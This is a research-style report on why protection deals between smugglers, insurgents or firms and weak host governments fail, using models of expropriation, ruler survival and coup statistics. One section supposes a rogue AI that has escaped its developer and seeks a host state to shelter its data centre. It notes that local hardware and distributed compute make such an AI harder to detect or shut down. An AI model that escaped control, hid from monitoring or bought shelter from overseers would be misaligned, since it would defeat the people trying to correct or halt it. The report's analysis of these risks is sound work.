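# How protection bargains between non-state actors and weak governments collapse

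## What a protection bargain is and the five ways it ends

A protection bargain is an arrangement in which a non-state actor pays a government, or people inside it, for shelter from enemies or from the law. Smugglers, insurgents and companies have made such deals. The client is the party that pays, and the host is the government, or faction within one, that takes the payment and controls the territory where the client lives or works. A weak government is one with little revenue, little control of its own forces or territory, or an insecure hold on power. Such governments have the most obvious reason to sell shelter, but also the most trouble keeping a promise for long.

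### What the client buys, and from whom

In a protection bargain, a non-state actor mostly pays officials not to act against it. *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia* (Snyder and Durán Martínez, 2009) describes officials who take a share of a criminal organisation's profits in exchange for not enforcing the law against it, or for enforcing it only against its rivals. The protection often includes warnings of coming raids.

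In *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, Byman (2005) argues that governments have sometimes helped terrorist groups as much by leaving a border unpoliced or ignoring fundraising as by deliberately aiding them. Many of the governments he studied took no payment. They left a group alone because the public liked its cause, or because it did not threaten them and tolerating it had few drawbacks. This kind of shelter becomes a bargain only when the host expects something in return.

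Hosts also sell active help, such as issuing passports and company registrations, refusing to extradite, or posting soldiers at the gate of a compound. A safe haven is territory where a group can keep its leaders or run its operations. Byman, Chalk and colleagues (2001) rank it among the most valuable things an outsider can give a guerrilla movement in *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, since fighters need somewhere to rest, train and arm. They surveyed 74 insurgencies active after the Cold War and judged that state support of some kind had played a major role in 44.

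A host must be able to inflict the harm it promises to withhold. Snyder and Durán Martínez point out that if the state cannot credibly threaten to enforce the law, criminals may prefer to keep their money and put up with occasional raids. Byman likewise does not count governments too weak to confront a group as passive sponsors. So the weak hosts that can sell protection fall within a fairly narrow range, strong enough to hurt the client but too poor or too insecure to refuse the money.

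What a protection bargain can cover depends on who sells it. A ruler with a firm grip can commit most of the state. A minister or a faction can commit only the services that obey them, and a local commander perhaps only a port and the road out of it. Clients like to have several sellers, as Snyder and Durán Martínez note, because competition among protectors lowers the price. But each seller can protect the client only within the area he controls, and the client may have to pay again or face prosecution in the next one. A single uncooperative office can also undo the whole bargain. Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002), in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, repeat a story about a senior official in New Delhi who doubted he could speed up a file but could stop one immediately.

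In return for protection, clients give hosts cash or a cut of revenue, build things the host wants, or do favours. According to an account cited by Snyder and Durán Martínez, Mexican traffickers gave the police information about competitors and arrests that earned officers promotions, and gave politicians campaign money. Lambsdorff and Teksoz list loans, gifts to charity and an American education for an official's relatives among the usual disguises for payments. Hosts often want obedience as well. Byman and colleagues found that states that back insurgents typically seek some control over them, and described state support as "often fickle".

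### Why no court will enforce it

A client that pays a police chief to stay away cannot sue if his officers come anyway, as a company could if it were locked out of a warehouse it had paid for. The English rule goes back to the judge Lord Mansfield. Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial law, quotes him as saying that courts do not help someone whose claim rests on an illegal or immoral act. Either party may raise the objection, including the one who took the money.

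In *World Duty Free v. Kenya*, Kenya defeated a company's claim by citing a bribe paid to its own president. World Duty Free had brought the arbitration claim over a 1989 agreement, and in 2002 it filed a document revealing that it had secretly paid President Daniel arap Moi to get the deal. Wolters Kluwer's *How Far Do Tribunals Have a Duty to Investigate Corruption?* puts the bribe at $2 million. After the disclosure, Kenya argued that the bribe made the contract void, as IISD's *World Duty Free v. Kenya* (2018) recounts. In 2006 the tribunal, acting under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, agreed that it could not uphold a claim on a contract obtained through corruption. Moi was never a party to the case, and the tribunal stated in its award that it had no jurisdiction over him.

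Some of what a host grants is legal, such as a licence or a tax exemption under a published law, and an honest investor may be able to take a breach of those terms to arbitration. But a host cannot lawfully promise that the police will ignore a crime, and a government that creates a special legal status by statute can usually repeal the statute.

The parties therefore have to enforce these deals themselves. Lambsdorff and Teksoz discuss repeated dealings, reputation, friendship, kinship, and what economists call hostages, meaning something valuable that one side hands over and forfeits if it defaults. A bribe paid in advance works this way. It ties the client to the deal, but it also tempts the official to keep the money and do nothing. Each side also knows the other's secret, and the official usually has more to fear from exposure because he can lose his post. That gives the client some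 leverage even after it has paid. Such a deal is a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that each side keeps it only while doing so is worth more than breaking it.

### The five endings

Protection bargains end, or turn sour, in five main ways.

In a **coup**, someone removes the seller by force. In a **succession**, he leaves office through a rule or a natural event, such as an election, a death, a resignation or a new appointment. In both cases the client loses the person who made the promise, and the office and its powers pass to someone who promised nothing. Lambsdorff and Teksoz include a simple change of office among the ordinary reasons why a corrupt official fails to deliver. A client can see an election coming and open talks with the likely winner, but plotters keep the date of a coup secret. Succession also covers changes in lower offices, such as the routine transfer of a police commander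 who protects the client.

In a **hold-up**, the host stays in place but demands better terms or seizes the asset after the client has made an investment it cannot take away. Seizure by a government without fair payment is expropriation, the extreme form of hold-up. In either form, the host wants what the client has and may be content for the client to stay and keep paying.

**Outside pressure** comes from a third party, usually another government, which may impose sanctions, threaten force, withhold aid or embarrass the host in public. The client becomes a liability once its presence does the host more harm than good. Pressure can also fail. Byman thinks military strikes on passive sponsors would tend to backfire, and sees some risk that economic penalties would too. Embarrassment proved surprisingly effective on Saudi Arabia but was not enough by itself.

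In a **betrayal**, the host hands over the client, or its leaders, location or records, to the client's enemies in return for something. A host that yields to outside pressure may only tell the client to leave, whereas one that betrays the client keeps it in place, often unaware, until its enemies arrive. Snyder and Durán Martínez use E for the reward, in praise or promotion, that an official would earn by enforcing the law. A criminal organisation with no rivals can bribe him with anything slightly above E. They treat E as a modest, one-time reward. If a foreign government adds a large bounty, E rises sharply, and the client must either match it or be worth more to the host through continued payments than the host would gain by handing it over.

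These categories overlap because they describe different things. Coup and succession concern who holds office, hold-up and betrayal concern what the office-holder does, and outside pressure concerns what foreigners do to him. In an invented case, a smuggling firm pays the president of a small coastal state $5 million a year for the use of a harbour, and spends $40 million on a pier. A neighbouring country retaliates with trade restrictions that cost the president $4 million a year (outside pressure), leaving him a yearly profit of $1 million. He knows the firm cannot move its pier, so he raises the fee to $10 million (hold-up), which increases his profit to $6 million. The neighbour then offers him $30 million to hand over the firm's owner. A president who expected ten more years in office would refuse, since the firm would bring him $60 million in that time. This one expects to lose next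 year's election, so he expects only $6 million more from the firm and accepts the offer (betrayal, brought on by a succession that has not happened yet). If the colonel who guards the harbour had deposed him a month earlier (coup), the colonel would have had the pier and owed the firm nothing.

The state expelled the smuggler under foreign pressure, but that pressure explains only a small part of how the bargain collapsed. Snyder and Durán Martínez describe a similar effect among Mexican officials in the 1990s. Once reforms began to rotate and dismiss them quickly, corrupt officials took as much as they could from each deal and gave up on lasting arrangements.

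### Why anyone asks this about AI

AI systems run on physical equipment, which has to stand on somebody's territory. The chips, data centres and electricity they need are called compute. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress, describes a data centre as a large facility housing thousands of specialised chips. The trained model consists of model weights, which are files of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable hardware. Unlike the chips, the weights can leave a country over a network cable.

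A government could therefore take payment to let a data centre run when others want it shut. The client might be a company avoiding the law at home. In the United States, for instance, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require the leading developers to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their models in a catastrophic-risk event, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. Or the client might be a criminal group. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a malicious actor using an AI for a large cyberattack as one example of a reason for an emergency shutdown of a data centre.

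The other example in that paper is a rogue AI, an AI system operating outside anyone's control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a loss of control scenario similarly and add that there is no clear path to regaining control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats such a system as a possible new class of threat actor that defence planners, used to states and human groups, have not prepared for.

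A rogue AI might want a host because a sheltered data centre would offer a lot of compute in one place with no cloud company watching, although everyone could find the building. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studies how outsiders might detect an AI that had escaped its developer and was gathering resources. It argues that the most capable AI reasoning passes through a small number of cloud companies, whose traffic gives the best chance of noticing such an AI, and that outsiders see less when an agent runs entirely on local hardware. Still, a rogue AI may not need a host at all. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) observes that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* expects a system spread over personal computers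 to be much harder to stop than one in a few data centres.

It is unclear how much the host could really promise. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, warns that a government with a legal claim over a data centre does not necessarily control it. Control depends on the government's power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

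All this is still hypothetical for rogue AI. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a real-world loss of control that they could test their methods against, though they thought the gap between current systems and such an agent was narrowing rapidly.

### The evidence, and the bargains nobody hears about

Almost all evidence on bought protection concerns human clients, and it comes from several kinds of work. Formal models show when a host gains by breaking its word. Cross-country statistics count fallen rulers, seized assets and sheltered armed groups, so they can give rates. Experiments, and natural experiments in which an outside event replaces one official and leaves a comparable one in place, come closest to isolating a single cause. Case histories give the order of events and sometimes the motives. Recent observation, for example of the scam compounds in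 Cambodia and Myanmar, covers bargains whose outcomes are not yet known. Scenario studies deal with AI directly, but the behavior of their hosts is assumed, not observed.

Nearly all the evidence is skewed because the bargains that come to light are not a fair sample of those people make. Both parties want secrecy, and neither has a reason to talk while the deal works. Several of the cases in Lambsdorff and Teksoz became public because the partners had fallen out and one denounced the other. A comparative study of contract law on Trans-Lex reports that lawyers in many countries complain of having few or no court cases on the contractual side of corruption. The Mexican racket that Snyder and Durán Martínez describe lasted from the 1940s to the late 1980s with relatively little violence, and such a bargain is easy to overlook until it breaks down.

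The distortion can be large. Suppose that out of 100 bargains 20 collapse and 80 last, and that the public learns of 18 of the collapses but only 4 of the survivors. Someone who studied those 22 cases would conclude that about four in five bargains fail, when the true figure is one in five. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones. The mix of known endings is probably skewed too, because a coup or an arrest makes the news and a quiet increase in the fee does not. Studies that start from a list of rulers or armed groups rather than a list of scandals are less biased, but they can still count only the shelter that somebody noticed.

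## Models of why a host government breaks its promise

Few protection bargains become public, so models are useful for working out when a host would gain by breaking one. Most come from research on foreign investment, where the client is a company with a mine or a factory and the payment is a tax. They apply fairly well to bribes, because courts can often do little more for a company in a dispute with a sovereign government than they can for a smuggler.

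### When seizing pays better than taxing

Shotts (2015), in *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem*, describes a game with two moves. A firm decides whether to spend K on a factory, and then the government decides whether to tax the factory or take it. The firm earns P₁ in the short run and P₂ in the long run, and it owes the government a share t of both. The government collects its share of P₁ either way, so only the long-run profit affects its choice. It seizes the factory when

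aP₂ + B − C > tP₂

The right side is the government's income if it keeps its promise. On the left, a is the fraction of the profit that the government thinks it could earn by running the factory itself, B is the political gain from seizing it, and C is the political cost. Shotts measures B and C in the same units as money, so that the government can weigh them against revenue.

The value of a is close to 1 if the factory makes a commodity with many buyers, and low if it makes a specialised part that only the parent company wants. The government acts on what it believes a to be, so an overconfident ruler may seize a business and then ruin it. B includes jobs for the ruler's friends and the votes of people who dislike the firm. C includes trouble with the firm's home government, the anger of its employees, and the loss of other potential investors.

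Suppose that P₂ = 100, t = 0.2, a = 0.2 and C = 20. Keeping the promise brings the host 20. Seizing the asset and running it would also bring 20, but the political cost cancels that out, so seizure is worth B. If B is 5, seizure is worth less than keeping the promise, and the deal holds. If a nationalist campaign raises B to 30, seizure is worth more, and the host breaks the deal even though the client has done nothing differently.

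A small share for the host makes seizure more likely because it leaves the host with little to lose. If B stays at 5 but the client bargains its payment down to 4% of profits, the host gets 4 from honouring the deal and 5 from breaking it. Weak governments are especially prone to this problem because investors consider them risky and so demand very good terms, which then add to the risk. Shotts gives the example of Shell, which negotiated most of the revenue from the Sakhalin II gas project in the early 1990s, when the future of Russia's government was unclear. After years of disputes, the Russian company Gazprom acquired the project's assets for less than their market value.

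A client in danger of seizure can offer the host a larger share. With B at 30, raising the share from 20% to 35% gives the host 35 and leaves the client 65 instead of nothing. Shotts knows of few companies that have done this voluntarily. He advises making the offer before the ruler announces a seizure, since a populist who backs down in public loses support. If B were 130, no offer would be enough, because the host would seize the asset even if the client handed over its whole profit.

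In this example a and t are equal, so the size of the profit doesn't matter. If a host can run the asset well enough that a exceeds t, a boom makes seizure more tempting. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found this pattern in nationalisations from 1960 to 2006, which were more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Shotts therefore suggests that firms smooth their earnings. If a is 0.5, t is 0.2, and C exceeds B by 33, the host seizes any asset earning more than 110. A client that earns either 50 or 150 then loses its asset in its first good year, while one that earns a steady 100 keeps it.

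The inequality also implies that an unstable government can be a reliable host. Shotts cites historical work by Haber, Razo and Maurer on mining and oil companies in Mexico between 1911 and 1929, a time of political upheaval. The historians argue that the companies were safe from expropriation because they paid a lot of tax, the government lacked the skill to run the mines and wells, and the United States backed the companies. In the model's terms, t was high, a was low and C was high.

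The power to seize assets can leave a host worse off. If the factory costs 40 and P₁ is 30, a firm that expects to keep only its short-run profit earns 24 after tax, less than it spent, so it stays away and the host forgoes 26 in taxes. Shotts thinks few companies invest when they expect to lose everything, and that the most likely to do so are sellers of consumer goods that can set up cheaply and profit quickly. Many criminal clients are presumably in a similar position, since an operation that recovers its costs within a few months can profit even under a host it does not trust.

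### What makes seizure costly

When Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971, Kennecott received nearly full compensation and Anaconda received none, according to Eden, Lenway and Schuler in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Kennecott had spent years raising C, the penalty the government would face for breaking its promise. Shotts recounts that it bought insurance from the US government in a form that would bring several agencies to its aid, and wrote its contracts so that European and Japanese customers would also put pressure on Chile.

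Local partners can have the same effect. Johns and Wellhausen (2016), in *Under One Roof*, argue that a government hurts a whole supply chain when it breaks its contract with one member, so the other members defend that member. They found that American companies brought fewer international legal actions against host governments in countries with more American supply-chain activity, and a survey of American subsidiaries in Russia supported the same conclusion. They also found support for the idea that governments break more contracts when they could run the business themselves, an ability represented by *a* in Shotts's model. After Romania seized assets of the Russian oil company Lukoil in October 2014, a Lukoil refinery closed and the government threatened to nationalise it. The Russian ambassador warned of the damage to the rest of Lukoil's Romanian business, and the refinery reopened after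 a week.

The host's reputation is a weaker restraint. According to Johns and Wellhausen, a broken promise may not deter the next investor, who may never hear of it, may expect a return large enough to justify the risk, or may think the victim's nationality or industry made it a special case. Shotts adds that a ruler who has already seized many firms loses little by seizing one more. Reputation restrains the host even less when the client's deal is secret, because the client can hardly warn others in public and has few respectable partners to speak up for it.

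Foreign pressure on the client's behalf can backfire, because it raises B along with C. Shotts mentions President Rafael Correa of Ecuador, who gained politically from standing up to American companies. A sanction also loses its force once the sender has imposed it. After Sri Lanka nationalised some American oil companies' facilities, the United States cut off aid in 1963 under the Hickenlooper Amendment. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, note that Sri Lanka then took over nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities, having no more aid to lose.

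By contrast, outsiders who want the host to give up a client can give it a reason to break its promise. Shotts does not discuss bounties, but they would count towards B. If the client is a fugitive whose business nobody else could run, a is close to zero, and the host compares the bounty, less any political cost, with the fees it would lose.

### How long the ruler expects to last

Those fees arrive over many years, and a ruler who may not be there to collect them will discount them. Let a client pay a ruler p each year. Let d be the discount factor, meaning the value today of one dollar due next year, and let s be the chance that a ruler in office this year is still in office the next. This year's payment is worth p to him, next year's is worth dsp, the one after that (ds)²p, and so on. The series adds up to

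p / (1 − ds)

If p is 10 and d is 0.9, loyalty is worth about 69 to a secure ruler (s = 0.95) but only about 27 to an insecure one (s = 0.7). A foreign government that offers 50 for the client can buy him from the insecure ruler but not from the secure one. A ruler would be indifferent to that offer if s were about 0.89, which is roughly a one-in-nine chance of losing office each year.

The client can try to outbid the reward. Matching an offer of 50 requires an annual fee of 7.25 with the secure ruler and 18.5 with the insecure one, so a weak host's loyalty costs about two and a half times as much. The formula assumes that a ruler who betrays the client gives up this year's fee. A ruler who can collect the fee before betraying the client has less to lose, and the value of keeping the bargain falls to 59 for the secure ruler and 17 for the insecure one.

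Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996) apply the same reasoning to whole economies in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*. They argue that an autocrat with a short time horizon gains by seizing any asset worth more now than the taxes it would yield him over that time. An autocrat who expects to rule for decades does better by protecting property and taxing it. They found that property and contract rights improve with an autocrat's time in power.

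Their data also help to choose realistic values for s. Between 1948 and 1982, an autocrat had a 32% chance of facing a coup attempt in his first year and a 20% chance in his second. The chance was below 10% in most years after the sixth. These figures overstate the risk of losing office by a coup, because many attempts fail, but they leave out elections and deaths.

Because the danger of losing power falls with time, a fixed s can make new rulers look more treacherous than they are. A new ruler might have a 30% chance of falling in the coming year but expect the risk to drop to 5% a year if he survives. The client would then be worth about 53 to him, so he would narrowly refuse the offer of 50. His choice depends on how secure he expects to become, which the client may have to guess, since a ruler who has heard about a plot in the barracks has good reason to keep it secret.

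Researchers disagree about how much a ruler's old age matters. Clague and colleagues play it down because even an 80-year-old man in the American life tables had more than five years left on average, and they think autocrats worry more about coups. But Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, cite Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's finding that growth worsens as autocrats age, perhaps because they plan less far ahead. The paper also reports Robinson's broader objection that some autocrats with a large personal stake in their economies wrecked them anyway. In his view, the rule of law and secure property can threaten a dictator's hold on power. A ruler might then refuse to honour a profitable bargain because it makes the client, or the client's friends, too strong.

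### Why the host's price rises

A bargain can also turn against the client while the same secure ruler stays in office. The economist Raymond Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A company gets good terms before it invests because it can go elsewhere and has skills the host needs. Once it has built a mine, it cannot take the mine away. Local firms learn the business, officials watch the profits leave the country, and the old terms start to look far too generous. The host then asks for more, starting perhaps with a higher tax and ending in some cases with expropriation. Vernon, as quoted by Shotts, thought the pressure began "almost from the moment that the signatures have dried".

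In a recent example, Mali's military government adopted a mining law in 2023 that raised state and local ownership of mines from 20% to as much as 35%. When the Canadian company Barrick Gold resisted, Mali arrested its employees, seized its gold stocks and restricted its exports, according to *Affirming Economic Sovereignty* (2026), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP). Barrick settled in November 2025, reportedly for $430 million. Gold had risen from $1,700 an ounce in 2020 to more than $5,000, and SWP thinks high prices and sunk costs explain why companies have put up with such treatment. Mali needed the money for a war, and it had already broken with Western donors and lost the aid they might otherwise have threatened to withdraw.

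Thomas and Worrall asked what kind of investment contract could survive when the host is free to seize a whole year's output. A deal with a known final year fails because the host would seize everything in that year. Expecting this, the investor would not invest that year, which makes the previous year the final one, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier year. The relationship therefore has to be open-ended. In their model, an investor whose output the host has seized never invests there again. The host keeps its word as long as the payment it receives this year plus the discounted value of all later payments is at least as large as the output it could seize now.

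This condition explains why investment starts small. A bigger investment produces more output for the host to steal, so larger promised future payments have to offset the gain from stealing it. The condition also explains why the host has to wait for its money. The host is equally happy with early and late payments of the same discounted value, but only payments still to come restrain it from stealing. As those payments draw nearer, they are worth more to the host, and the investor can safely invest more.

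Thomas and Worrall give a numerical example of this pattern. The efficient investment is $1 million a year. Good and bad years are equally likely, and an investment of $I million produces nothing in a bad year and $4√I million in a good one. With a discount factor of 7/8, the investor starts with about $260,000. A good year then produces about $2 million, which is exactly what the promised future is worth to the host, so the host does not seize the money. After each good year the investor puts in more, first about $430,000, then about $700,000, and finally the full $1 million.

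The host gets nothing in the first two good years and about $250,000 in the third. From then on, about $890,000 in each good year is enough to keep it from breaking its promise. The value of the relationship roughly doubles for the host, from $1.8 million to $3.6 million, and falls for the investor from about $5.6 million to $4.4 million. The investor's position has weakened, as Vernon expected, but the investor planned for this and neither side has broken a promise. Thomas and Worrall kept the investor's declining return as a main result in the published version of the work (1994).

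A contract can achieve less when the host cares less about the future. In the same example, the most the investor can pay without losing money is $2 million in each good year, or $1 million a year on average. The host prefers these payments, continued indefinitely, to seizing $4 million now only if its discount factor is at least 2/3. If the bargain ends with the ruler, the discount factor should also include his chance of survival. The secure ruler from the loyalty example has a combined factor of 0.855, which is high enough for the full investment. The insecure ruler has a factor of 0.63, so investment can reach only about 85% of the efficient level, and at that level the investor earns nothing.

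Two of the assumptions favour the investor. A poor government, or a ruler who needs to pay his soldiers this month, may be unable to wait for the money. Thomas and Worrall show that the general pattern still holds if the host is not too averse to risk, although it may then need some payment from the start. The investor's threat never to return is also somewhat doubtful, since both sides could gain by starting again after a seizure. When Thomas and Worrall allow for that in another example, the discount factor needed for efficient investment rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A client with nowhere else to hide would find it especially hard to threaten never to return.

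Companies seem to understand the value of holding back some of their investment. In 1981 Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project at Cold Lake in Canada after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. The company later resumed the project in six stages, and one executive explained to a researcher that they wanted to be sure the incentives were still there.

### The objection from manufacturing

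Vernon developed his argument for natural resources, and it applied much less well to other industries. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power explained relations between companies and governments well enough, but he did not find the inherent shift of power towards the host that researchers had seen in mining and oil. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature and the factory was not closely integrated into a global network. Where the technology kept changing, the company's power declined very slowly and might even grow.

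Case studies supported his view. Eden and colleagues describe research by Bennett and Sharpe on foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government was strongest when the companies first entered because they wanted access to the market. Afterwards the companies built ties to local suppliers and dealers and became harder to pressure. Vachani studied American, British and European subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985 and found that companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better able to keep their terms in the long run. The finding about size is hard to reconcile with the theory that a large investment gives the government power over the company that made it.

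By the early 2000s many scholars of international business had concluded that the bargains "seldom obsolesce" and that governments now courted foreign companies instead of squeezing them. According to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), Vernon had argued in his last book, published in 1998, that the calm was temporary and that hosts would go on asking "What have you done for me lately?" He expected trouble over the big power and utility projects that Asian governments were opening to foreigners.

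Thomas and Worrall replied to Kobrin that the obsolescing bargain should apply to manufacturing too, unless some opposing force was especially strong. They deduced this from their model, which does not establish what happens in real factories. Kobrin judged success by the percentage of the subsidiary that the company still owned, while Thomas and Worrall used the expected value of future returns, which can fall without any change in ownership.

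Eden and colleagues gave up more of the original theory. They proposed a broader model of repeated bargaining over policy, in which either side can gain, and kept the obsolescing bargain as a useful but rare special case. Their view seems about right for legal investors. The obsolescing bargain is well supported for clients whose main asset is expensive, fixed in place and easy for others to run, but doubtful for those who keep bringing the host something it cannot make for itself. A smuggler's pier is like a mine in this respect, while his contacts abroad are more like a carmaker's technology. Data centre operators could perhaps delay a broken promise in a similar way by bringing in newer chips.

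### Which endings the models explain, and what they omit

Shotts's inequality mainly explains expropriation, and its terms B and C also allow for outside pressure. The loyalty formula explains betrayal but takes the chance of losing office as given. None of these models explains why a ruler falls or how his successor will treat the client.

Vernon, and later Thomas and Worrall, explain the milder kind of hold-up, in which the host keeps raising its price. In Thomas and Worrall's contract, the host never seizes anything because the parties have foreseen every temptation to do so and agreed terms that outweigh it. The bargain then collapses only if something happens that the parties did not foresee, such as a sudden drop in the ruler's chance of survival. In Guriev and colleagues' model of a continuing relationship in the oil industry, by contrast, governments do nationalise when oil prices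 are high, even though doing so is wasteful.

All the models treat the host government as a single actor with one set of interests. Shotts warns that a firm tied too closely to one faction may lose its asset when another takes power, and that a local business partner may cheat it as readily as the government would, but his equation includes neither danger. A police chief might hand over a client whom the president still wants to keep, collecting the reward while the president loses the income. Adding up the gains and losses for the government as a whole would then give the wrong prediction.

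Mistakes also matter. Shotts's game has no uncertainty, though he says real political risk always involves it. He allows a government to overrate its ability to run a factory, but a client can also misjudge how secure the ruler is or how angry the voters are. In 2009, World Cup qualifying matches between Egypt and Algeria set off nationalist riots in both countries. Soon afterwards, Algeria demanded hundreds of millions of dollars from the local subsidiary of an Egyptian telephone company, alleging unpaid taxes. The company probably could not have accounted for the effect of the matches when estimating B.

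B can also include ideological motives, but if it covers anything a ruler might want, the inequality can be made to fit every seizure after the fact and predicts very little beforehand. Thomas and Worrall cite an earlier study in which Kobrin found that 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up their investments between 1960 and 1976. He judged that mass seizures for ideological reasons happened in only a small minority of those countries. Ideology looks much more important when seizures are measured by value. Thomas and Worrall also cite an estimate that governments took nearly 20% of all foreign-owned assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, and Cuba accounted for most of that. No tax rate would have dissuaded Fidel Castro, who had promised in 1960 to keep taking until "not even the nails of their shoes are left".

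## Cross-country statistics on fallen rulers, seized assets and sheltered armed groups

The loyalty formula requires an estimate of a ruler's chance of keeping office from one year to the next. Researchers can estimate this from existing records of coups and changes of leader since the mid-twentieth century. Other researchers have counted the foreign assets that governments seized and the armed groups they sheltered. Nobody collected these data to study bought protection, so they are only partly suited to that purpose.

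### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227, about half, succeeded. A later version of their list has 491 attempts and 245 successes over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or an attempt in about 4% of country-years and a success in about 2%.

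The figures depend heavily on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026, which puts the yearly risk of a successful coup closer to 4%. Powell and Thyne leave out conspiracies because they are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. They merged 14 earlier lists into 1,259 alleged coups and rejected about 810, including 171 where they could not confirm that anything had happened and 153 where earlier researchers had mistaken an insurgency for a coup.

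Some of the events they rejected would still have deprived a client of its protector. For example, Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979, but that was a foreign invasion, not a coup. In 52 other rejected cases, a ruler already in office seized extra powers, and his clients presumably kept their deals.

A worldwide average is also a poor guide to any particular host. Only 94 countries had a coup attempt between 1950 and 2010. Bolivia has had 23 attempts since 1950, of which 11 succeeded, or about one successful coup every seven years. Venezuela has had 13 attempts, all of which failed.

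The risk has also changed over time. There were 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 in 1966. By the decade before 2021 there was about one a year, according to Noon Post, which cites Powell and Thyne's data. Five succeeded in 2021, four in Africa and one in Myanmar. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports that soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and tried to in Benin within eight weeks in late 2025. Powell and Thyne provisionally added the 29 August 2026 attempt in Niger to their data and announced that larger updates would soon lead to substantial revisions, so any current rate is also provisional.

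### The odds that a bargain outlives its seller

A client can lose its protector in many ways besides a coup. The standard dataset on changes of leader, Archigos, stops in 2015. *Political Leaders' Affiliation Database* (Bomprezzi, Dreher and colleagues, 2025) covers 177 countries from 1989 to 2023. Princeton University's catalogue entry for an earlier version gives a total of 1,044 leaders between 1989 and 2018. If 177 of them were already in office at the start, there were 867 changes of leader in about 5,300 country-years, or roughly 16% a year. This is approximate because some of the countries did not exist in 1989 and some leaders may have served more than once.

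A ruler who has the same chance q of losing office every year has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of still being in office after n years. If q is 15%, he has a 44% chance of lasting five years and a 20% chance of lasting ten.

| Yearly risk of losing office | Still in office after 5 years | Still in office after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% |
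| 30% | 17% | 3% |

A client that needs ten years to recover the cost of a pier would therefore be unwise to rely on one ruler's promise, even a sincere one. The ruler also has less reason to be sincere, because at 15% a year, an annual fee of 10 is worth about 43 to him under the loyalty formula, so he would accept a bounty of 50.

Ordinary succession removes far more rulers who sell protection than coups do (16% versus 2%), so a client of an elected government should worry mostly about the next election. In autocracies, coups account for about a third of all exits, so a dictator's client also has to consider the risk of a coup.

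The table assumes that all rulers face the same risk, which makes long survival look rarer than it is. Suppose that half of all rulers have a 5% yearly risk of losing office and the other half 25%. The average is still 15%, but 51% of all rulers would last five years and 33% would last ten. Roughly nine in ten of those still in office after ten years would be from the lower-risk half. A client can therefore learn something about a ruler's risk from how long the ruler has already survived.

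The Standard's *Africa coups* describes how army officers overthrew President Ali Bongo of Gabon in August 2023, less than an hour after officials had declared him the winner of an election. His family had ruled the country for 55 years.

New rulers are usually the riskiest protectors. Clague and colleagues found that autocrats face a 32% risk of a coup attempt in their first year. If about half of attempts succeed, that implies perhaps a 16% chance of falling to one, before allowing for other ways of losing office. Of the 308 leaders who took office irregularly between 1945 and 2015, 158 (51%) also lost it irregularly, compared with 14.5% of leaders who took office by regular means. A client whose protector has just fallen to a coup will thus probably have to seek protection from someone who is in danger of being overthrown too.

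In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and blamed him for failing to defeat jihadist insurgents. Tchiani became transitional president in 2025, which extended military rule until at least 2030. But the war went badly, and in August 2026 soldiers fought his forces in the capital for several hours before the government regained control. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that military rule and a long insurgency reinforce each other. He says officers take power because of a war, fail to win it, and lose the support of the junior soldiers dying in it.

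Soldiers outside the capital did not always obey Tchiani's orders either. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over supplies and living conditions, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. A client with a site near that garrison would have needed the goodwill of the soldiers there as well as Tchiani's.

Slow growth can bring down a ruler, but a ruler who is about to fall can also frighten investors and slow growth. Burke (2011), in *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, tried to separate these effects using data on 160 countries from 1963 to 2001. He used only changes in growth caused by world commodity prices, incomes in export markets, rainfall and temperature, which politics within one country seldom affects. Slower growth made leaders more likely to lose office, both by regular means and through events such as coups. The effect was similar in democracies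 and autocracies.

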